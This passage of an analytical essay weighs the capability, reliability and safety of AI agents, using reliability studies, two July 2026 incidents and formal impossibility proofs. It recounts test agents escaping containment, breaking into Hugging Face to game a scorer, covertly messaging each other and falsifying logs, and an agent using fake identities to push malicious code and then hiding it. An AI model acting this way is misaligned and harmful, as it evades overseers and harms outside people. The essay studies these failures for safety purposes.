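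Running an agent on the same task several times gives better evidence. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. They would have expected about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría, whose study Zhao also discusses, examined how much the 50 per cent horizon shrinks if an agent has to succeed four times in a row. With a constant failure rate, four attempts at a one-hour task are as risky as one attempt at a four-hour task, so the horizon should shrink by a factor of four. It shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Both results suggest that much of an agent's unreliability comes from particular tasks it cannot do, rather than from bad luck on tasks it can.

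Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no model for which the failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if mistakes accumulated. The same pattern would appear if tasks' difficulty for AI grew faster than the time people need to do them. In the newer data, the apparent rise disappeared for the strongest models when Zhao excluded tasks for which METR had only estimated the human times. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and coding, so others need to check its positive findings. Its warning about what the curve can show is more secure because it rests on older results in statistics.

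The 80 per cent horizons are also uncertain. Zhao reports that when Jonas Moss allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, the 80 per cent horizon changed by about a factor of ten. METR's tasks are unlike much real work. Ord notes that a program could mark all of them, that agents did not have to deal with other agents, and that resource limits were lax.

The uncertainty is far greater at 99 per cent reliability. Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, while a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the model's 50 and 80 per cent horizons, gives about seven seconds. We cannot tell from METR's data which is closer. To show 99 per cent reliability at one task length, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of that length without failing any. METR's two public data sets contain only 170 and 228 tasks, of all lengths.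 They include tens of thousands of runs, but repeated runs of the same task mainly show how reliable an agent is on that task.

This matters less to a company that wants an agent to do one recurring job, such as checking invoices in a standard format. If agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given kind of task, the company can learn what it needs to know by testing the agent on 300 representative invoices. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model or the invoices changed. A company that wants an agent for whatever work comes up can't draw a representative sample, because it doesn't yet know what the work will be.

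## Whether reliability and safety have risen with capability in AI agents

AI agents can complete far longer and harder tasks than they could in early 2024. If the optimists are right that developers make a product dependable in the course of making it useful, agents should also have become more reliable and safer. METR's time horizons cannot show whether this has happened, because they record only whether an agent completed a task, not whether it would do so again, whether it could tell that it was likely to fail, or what damage it did along the way.

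### Fifteen models over two years

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured capability, reliability and safety separately for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The Princeton researchers used two sets of tasks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second came from τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, in which an agent talks to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

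Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They asked each agent how confident it was after it had finished, and had another AI model check the records for broken rules. They summarised the results in twelve metrics, which fall into four groups:

| Property | What the metrics cover | Newer models compared with older ones |
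|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same | Little improvement, and outcomes and costs still vary a lot |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions | Most models cope well with faults and new formats, but many still stumble over rewording |
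| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches success better, but separates successes from failures better only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the breaches are | Far fewer breaches, most of them minor or moderate |

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly than Leveson does, treating all four properties as parts of it. Their definition of safety is narrower than hers because it covers only the harm an agent does while attempting a legitimate task. They therefore did not test whether agents resist attackers or whether they help people who want to do damage.

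### How the study scores consistency

The metric for consistency of outcome distinguishes an agent that always solves the same tasks from one that solves different tasks each time. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, that task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the mean over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest has a p of 1 or 0 on each task, so it scores 1. An agent that solves every task in 80 per cent of its runs has the same accuracy, but its p is 0.8 on each task, so it scores 0.36.

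Running each task only five times inflates the scores of inconsistent agents, so the agents tested may be less consistent than they appear. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on every run would, by luck, succeed all five times on about a third of tasks, and its expected score would be 0.49 instead of its true score of 0.36.

The study's overall score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. The score improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because its customer service tasks have more structure, but they say differences in difficulty or in how they ran the tests may also have contributed.

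Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Princeton's *Key Findings*, an online summary of the results, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Part of the effect may also come from the way consistency is scored. A weak agent that fails a task in all five runs scores 1 for consistency on it. If a better model solves that task in two of five runs, the score drops to 0.04. Some of the inconsistency is thus a sign that agents have begun to solve harder tasks. It is still a problem for users, who cannot tell in advance whether a particular run will work.

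An agent's confidence can help users decide which answers to check, but only if it differs between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and always reports 70 per cent confidence. Its confidence matches its success rate perfectly, but users can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Newer models report confidence that matches their success rate much more closely. On GAIA, however, they are not noticeably better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they solve than to those they fail, and some of the latest are worse.

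Newer models break fewer rules, which is the clearest good news. On τ-bench, the most common breach is charging or refunding the wrong amount. To calculate safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity of the breaches, then subtract the result from 1. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious breach on 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor breach on 4 per cent. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

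The sample is also too small to rule out such disasters. Five runs of each of the 26 tasks make 130 runs. If the runs were independent and an agent broke no rules in any of them, its true breach rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent by the 3/n rule.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They used only two sets of tasks and, for each, only one version of the software that connects a model to its tools. The AI model that judged the breaches may have made mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably have chosen different metrics. They also corrected an error in their formula for consistency after readers of an earlier version of the paper noticed it. The study does not cover later models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, so it cannot show whether consistency has improved since.

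### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

One objection to the study is that reliability needs no separate attention, because a sufficiently capable agent will succeed every time. The formula for consistency partly supports this, since an agent with near-perfect accuracy must also be consistent. An agent that succeeds in a fraction *a* of its runs has a consistency score of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent.

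But this guarantee holds only for the tasks and conditions of the test. An agent could solve 99 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and still fail when a customer phrases a request unusually. High accuracy also doesn't limit the damage that the remaining failures cause. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Few companies would keep an agent that did this once in 100 tasks, even though its accuracy would be excellent.

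How much reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. According to Rabanser and colleagues, coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers review what they produce. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, but it may be unacceptable if nobody reviews its actions. This weakens the optimists' premise that an unreliable product is not very useful. Customers will buy one if they can catch its mistakes themselves, and the developer then has less reason to make it more reliable until customers want to stop checking.

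The results also give the optimists some support. Calibration, the match between confidence and success, and obedience to rules have both improved noticeably. From the pattern of results, Rabanser and colleagues infer that developers trained for these two, and that consistency has lagged because developers have not yet made it a target. If they are right, the lack of progress on consistency reflects developers' priorities more than a limit of the technology.

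### Whether failures are random or systematic

An agent that repeats a task may fail the same way each time or differently from one run to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated which kind of failure dominates as models become more capable and tasks become harder. They divided a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, the part that changes.

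Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a mean squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same mean squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent calculation based on probabilities.

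The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. A larger share of a model's error was random when it reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so it isn't just a result of harder questions taking longer.

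As Qwen3 models got larger, randomness accounted for a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, although this trend was noisy.

A model's random errors can fall even as they make up a larger share of its total error. Suppose a new model cuts error due to bias from 60 to 5 and error due to variance from 40 to 15. Both kinds of error have fallen, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, has risen from 40 to 75 per cent. The study therefore shows only that the errors capable models still make on hard tasks may be more erratic, not that these models are less reliable than weaker ones.

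Erratic errors are easier to remove when a task can be repeated. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers made models more coherent, because random errors tend to cancel out. A user can combine several attempts at a calculation or a draft, but not at an action that cannot be undone, such as sending money to the wrong account.

Hägele and colleagues expect AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but think it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They think this makes it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They tested models from 2025, mostly on questions with a known answer. In July 2026, agents based on newer models behaved in a way that only partly fits the researchers' forecast.

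### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers mainly the week of the attack, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report also cover the training before it.

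OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. The agents could install software through an internal service, which OpenAI had set up partly so that they would not need to contact outside sites directly. They found ways to leave each other messages on this service, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. A measure intended to reduce risk became their main way out, which is consistent with Perrow's warning that added safeguards can create new dangers.

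METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had already found a way to produce the secret strings without exploiting the programs as intended. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check their method, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to fooling it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the agents could have submitted the strings days earlier, and the break-in didn't raise their scores.

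#### What kind of failure it was

The trouble started partly because the agents lacked the capability to solve some of their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent would have done no harm if it had recognised that its task was impossible, reported this and stopped, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

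Unreliability, in the sense of random variation, explains much less. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board, but of the 533 already using it when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. The behaviour was therefore rare across the whole test but highly consistent among agents that could read each other's messages. Testing agents one at a time might not have revealed it. Nearly all the agents were copies of two models, so they were likely to respond to the same message in the same way, and their failures were far from independent.

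The strongest evidence of misalignment is that many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. The instructions told them to use only the intended flaw. In its written reasoning before acting, one agent described using someone else's password on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against finding a solution. METR found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but could give the others useful information, so pursuing a high individual score does not explain everything they did.

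At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agents whose records METR examined had also falsified part of those records. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring program, not people. Even so, anyone who judges an agent's safety from a record of its actions needs to keep that record where the agent cannot alter it.

OpenAI had also contained the agents badly. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 27 June, its security staff traced an alert to agents that were using the internal service to exchange messages, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI removed the access, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests two days later. The company says that the leaders responsible for its response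 did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. This history resembles the ignored warnings that Hopkins describes more than an unforeseeable accident.

Protections that might have prevented the attack already existed. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its public products, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI produced these results itself and designed the experiments knowing what had gone wrong. The results still suggest that, as with the interlocks missing from the Therac-25, the developer had a safeguard and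 did not use it where it was needed.

#### Whether greater capability made it worse

Greater capability made the outcome worse. A weaker agent with the same inclination to cheat could not have found previously unknown security flaws and combined them into an attack. Together, the agents also did things that METR thinks even a long-running agent could not have done alone. Agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them to do.

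But the type of capability mattered as well as the amount. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The 95 per cent figure does not show how much more likely the research model was to misbehave, because the figure also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

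The attack both supports and challenges the forecast by Hägele and colleagues. Hundreds of agents pursued the same unintended aim for days, which would be surprising if capable models failed mostly at random. But that aim was a form of reward hacking, which Hägele and colleagues had singled out as a growing concern. The agents were also far from perfectly organised, as they interrupted each other's work and one accidentally impersonated another.

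METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

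### What training for capability can cost in safety

Developers reward a model in training when it completes a task, but they do not always notice how it did so. OpenAI's investigation shows how this can make a model more capable and less safe at once. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there.

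OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that such probing of forbidden systems became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents was about as common throughout, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began when models it had trained to collaborate through an approved tool started collaborating without one.

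These findings are close to a direct measurement of how much training for capability can reduce safety, but they do not show that the reduction is unavoidable. OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks or reward cheating. A training run with the same goals, solvable tasks and better detection of cheating might have produced a persistent model that broke fewer rules. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell how much of the rise in rule-breaking came from persistence and how much from faults in the training. The Princeton results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off, since the newest models in that study were both more accurate and less likely to break rules.

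Safety measures can also reduce capability. Testers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests because the filters would prevent them from seeing everything a model can do. Making an agent less persistent can also limit what it achieves. OpenAI's models had solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once. An agent that gave up early would have caused less trouble on the other 198, but it would also have abandoned some of the 700 that it could have solved with more effort. To evaluate a safeguard, a developer would have to count both the attacks it prevents and the legitimate tasks it causes an agent to leave unfinished.

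### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found related behaviour in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. They stopped the test within about an hour and later reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In ten of the runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions:

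| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

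It is less certain that these agents were misaligned than in the Hugging Face case. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI also cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real rather than simulated. An agent that deceives a fictional person in a security exercise may simply be doing the exercise. But editing posts to conceal an attack after a real person has objected is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of the rules.

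The difficulty of the task contributed here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Correcting faulty tasks would therefore help, but probably not eliminate the behaviour.

The agents did not break out of their isolated environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI also had no monitoring designed to follow the agents while they worked. A human reviewer's caution stopped the malicious code, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

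Capability made the attempt more dangerous, because a weaker model could not have run such a campaign against the project's maintainers. It is less clear from the table that more capable models are more likely to make such an attempt. The nine runs of Mythos 5 were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and some agents reused accounts and material that others had left behind. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also reflect how their developers trained them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day, and that some of the models' attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

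### Rarer breaches that can do more damage

The Princeton study found that newer agents break fewer rules, yet some of the most capable models were behind the incidents of July 2026. Both can be true because harm depends on how often breaches happen and how much damage each one does. Suppose a new agent breaks rules a tenth as often as its predecessor, but each breach does 100 times as much damage. The expected harm is ten times as great, even though a test that only counts breaches would show a large improvement.

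The conditions also differed. The agents in the Princeton study's customer service tasks had a limited set of tools and could do little more than change a booking or pay the wrong refund. Those at OpenAI and AISI had very difficult or impossible tasks, powerful tools, weakened safeguards and some route to the internet, and many of OpenAI's ran for days. A company that uses an agent to answer customers can avoid most of these conditions, but a developer will often create them on purpose to find out what its newest model can do, before it knows how the model behaves. AI agents may therefore have become safer for ordinary customers but more dangerous to test.

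## Whether any combination is ruled out by mathematical proof

The incidents of July 2026 can't show that it is impossible for AI to be capable, reliable and safe at once, because better engineering might have prevented them. A mathematical proof could show this if the three properties contradicted one another. Researchers have published several such proofs, but they often define the properties far more strictly than engineers do, and the implications for engineers depend on those definitions.

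### A program that does the opposite of the prediction

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an AI system can have at most two of three properties. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

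Their simplest example concerns a system, A, that predicts whether programs finish or run for ever. Someone writes a program, G, that contains a copy of A and works as follows:

1. G runs A on G's own code.
2. If A answers that G finishes, G enters an endless loop.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

G does the opposite of what A predicts, running for ever if A predicts that it will finish and stopping if A predicts that it will run for ever. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and G then stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G finishes, but A cannot give that answer without making it false.

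This version assumes that A always answers eventually, since otherwise G would wait for ever. The full proof avoids the assumption by giving G a written record of A's working instead of making it run A. G checks each step in the record, and if the steps are valid and end with A certifying a program, G runs that program on the same input and returns a different output. If the record showed A certifying G, G's output would therefore have to differ from itself. Panigrahy and Sharan state this step for any A, but it works only if A is accurate. If A certified G wrongly, G could call itself for ever and produce no output, so there would be no contradiction. The theorem still holds because it concerns accurate systems.

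A different AI system could prove that G finishes, and a program that consulted a person and did the opposite of what the person said would defeat the person in the same way. The proof therefore does not show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does. Improving A doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone can write a new G for each version.

The impossibility remains when the question is whether a program will finish within a time limit. For any limit, some program has a short proof that it will not finish in time, yet an accurate system A must answer "don't know" about that program unless A runs for almost the whole limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that estimate the probability that a program will finish. Even if the estimate only has to be within 25 percentage points of the true probability whenever the system answers,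 the system must abstain on some program that finishes at least 99 per cent of the time.

The definitions matter more to engineers than the surprising conclusion. A system that solved every problem its customers had but abstained on G, an artificial program, would not count as reasoning at human level, even though that one abstention would hardly change its success rate over many tasks. The definition of accuracy is just as strict, since a single error in a trillion answers violates it. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect system, but not one that is very capable and very rarely wrong.

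### What a gatekeeper can check

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published Rice's theorem in 1953. It shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program does for every program, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever deletes a customer's files. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

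The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M in isolation and deletes the customer's files if M finishes. The new program is harmless exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell harmless programs from harmful ones would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

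In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this reasoning to a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI agent's program may run. One example program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. A million steps of testing revealed no violation, but nobody can currently certify that the program is safe.

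What a gatekeeper can check also depends on the kind of rule. If the rule prohibits an action, the gatekeeper can catch every program that breaks it by running each one until it takes that action, but no method can confirm every program that complies. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all those that don't. A time limit makes both rules checkable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the whole limit. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program, since someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs of this kind, and only the one that used the full time was always right.

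Ordinary programs seldom cause this difficulty. Of 2.2 million random programs that Pérez-Acle generated, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is less reassuring for AI agents, which may themselves be the adversary, as OpenAI's agents were when they looked for ways to fool their scoring program.

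A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, however. It can admit those it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, works this way. Rejecting harmless programs means losing some capability. Pérez-Acle tested a set of very simple model programs, admitting only those that contained no forbidden operation anywhere. This rule never admitted an unsafe program, but the share of safe ones it admitted fell from 72 to 47 per cent as the models grew from three states to five.

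Engineers can also choose rules that are easier to check. For example, they can verify that a program publishes a signed statement before acting, but they cannot prove from any finite record of its behaviour that it will never do harm.

### Systems that change themselves

An AI system that rewrites its own code poses a further problem, because a safety certificate for one version may not apply to the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to this case. Whether a modification would change a system's safety status is a question about the system's behaviour, so under certain conditions no algorithm can answer it for every system.

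Suppose a system prints the number 1 if it ever solves a certain puzzle, and otherwise prints nothing. Its next modification will make it take a harmful action instead of printing 1. The system is safe now, but it will stay safe only if the puzzle has no solution, and no algorithm can determine for every puzzle whether it has one.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, so developers cannot maximise both safety and generality. This goes further than the theorem, because even if no method works for every system, engineers may be able to prove something about one system and the changes they allow it to make. For example, the system might be allowed to rewrite everything except a small, protected module that blocks a dangerous command. Its behaviour could then keep changing, but it could never issue that command.

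The derivation also has a gap, because the theorem covers all systems, safe or unsafe, but the conclusion is about systems already known to be safe. In the paper's own example, a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification removes its answers to all inputs but one. Anyone who knows that the system is safe before the modification can predict that it will be unsafe afterwards. Some modifications, such as the one in the puzzle example, are unpredictable in general, but the theorem does not show that all of them are. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can, at least in principle, check one fixed, finite system, and that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe.

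### Advice that an attacker can also read

An AI system may also face a conflict between helping one person and not helping that person's enemy. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It refused to tell them how to make a coworker unhappy, but when they said that a coworker might try to make them unhappy and asked what to expect, it listed likely tactics, which a bully could also use.

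To find out whether cleverer advice could avoid this, they model a game in which an attacker gains whatever a defender loses. Both players know the payoffs, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, so an AI advises them. The attacker can solve every problem the defender can. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
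- In at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out his.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The attacker is at least as able as the defender, so he can use the advice to work out her best strategy. In almost all games of this kind, he can then find his own best strategy by solving a set of linear equations.

The result is trivial unless the attacker needs the AI's advice to find his best strategy. Finding it unaided is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the model, the attacker can solve only problems in DET, a class of problems that reduce to computing the determinant of a matrix, which includes solving the linear equations he faces. Computer scientists believe but have not proved that DET is strictly smaller than P.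 If the two classes were equal, the attacker could find his best strategy without help, and the conflict would not come from the AI's advice.

An ordinary computer can solve many problems in P, so this attacker is unusually weak. Mattsson and colleagues therefore give another version, in which a defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. If the defender can divide them exactly evenly, the attacker should attack one of the targets two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, he should attack each target half the time. With many resources, it can be extremely hard to work out whether an even division is possible, but the defender's best strategy reveals the answer. The advice matters here only if P is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions computers can check quickly. Most computer scientists also believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

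The theorem requires the AI to be as helpful as possible in every game, but slightly less complete advice can sometimes help only the defender. In one example, the world is in one of four equally likely states. The defender's choice alone decides the outcome in two of them, and the attacker's alone decides it in the other two. If the AI always reveals the state, each player wins half the time. If it reveals the state only when the defender's choice matters, she wins 75 per cent of the time. Other knowledge is harder to divide, because repairing a software flaw and exploiting it require many of the same facts.

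Developers can also avoid giving both sides the same advice. Mattsson and colleagues mention that companies already give only approved users early access to some of the most advanced models, and that an AI could ask questions that a genuine victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would. An attacker may still pretend to be a defender if the advice is valuable enough. The theorem rules out an assistant that gives anonymous defenders everything they need while withholding something from equally able attackers.

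### The claim that safe systems have "measure zero"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much more sweeping claim that safe networks form a set of "measure zero" among all possible networks. A line on a sheet of paper has measure zero in this sense because it has no area, so a random pinprick has no chance of hitting it.

Yao treats each network as a point in a space whose coordinates are the network's adjustable values. Every network has a safety margin that changes continuously with these values, and a network is safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network's margin below ε. This may be true if the margin is exactly ε, but it is false if the margin is larger. Because the margin changes continuously, all networks close enough to one with a margin of 2ε are also safe, and together they fill a positive volume. A single network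 with a margin above ε would therefore disprove the claim.

Yao's own experiment does not support the claim either. Of 50,000 simple policies sampled at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) met the experiment's safety threshold. If safe policies formed a set of measure zero, the sample should have contained none.

Safe systems may still be rare, but rarity alone would not make them impossible to build. A network with random weights can almost never translate French, but developers routinely train networks that can, because training does not search at random. Yao argues that training would also miss the safe networks, but this argument assumes that they form an extremely thin set, which is the point in dispute.

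A more solid result in the same paper is that checking whether a network is safe on every possible input can be as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables. With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are about a billion combinations, and there may be just one that is dangerous. But this describes the hardest cases, and engineers can try to avoid building systems that are so hard to check.

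### What engineers can prove about one system

Engineers need adequate evidence about one program, not every possible program, and they can design that program to make the evidence easier to obtain. They also do not need to eliminate all risk. Bridge builders greatly reduced failures without a method for judging every conceivable structure. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*).

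Software engineers have gone further with seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). Its developers wrote a formal specification and a more detailed version that could be run. They proved that each stage, down to the C code, correctly implements the one before, and checked every step with a program called Isabelle/HOL. They later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the kernel contains no buffer overflows, a common type of flaw that attackers exploit, if the proof's assumptions hold. It also performs about as well as other fast kernels of its type, so proving it correct did not require making it slow.

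The system can still fail if those assumptions are wrong. The assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include that some assembly code is correct and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. *HYDRA* (2017), a design for checking remote devices that uses seL4, adds that the proof assumes attackers cannot learn secrets by timing the kernel's operations. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) notes that the proof ignores leaks through the timing of the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory. An attacker could therefore steal a secret even if the proof contains no error. seL4's own advice to people who worry about the proof is to worry about the assumptions, which are "much more likely to cause problems".

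The proofs also took a lot of work. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that a later proof, about how information flows through 8,830 lines of C, ran to 27,756 lines and took about 51 person-months. This proof built on the earlier one, so the total work was greater. The developers kept the kernel small by leaving complex functions to other programs, which the proof does not cover.

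A trained AI model is hard to verify in the same way because its parts have no specifications to check them against. Engineers could instead verify the software that confines it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal service, and a proof could rule out many such flaws if the service were simple enough. Ruling them out would limit what an unreliable or misaligned model could do, even if nobody could prove anything about the model itself.

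### Guaranteed safe AI and its model of the world

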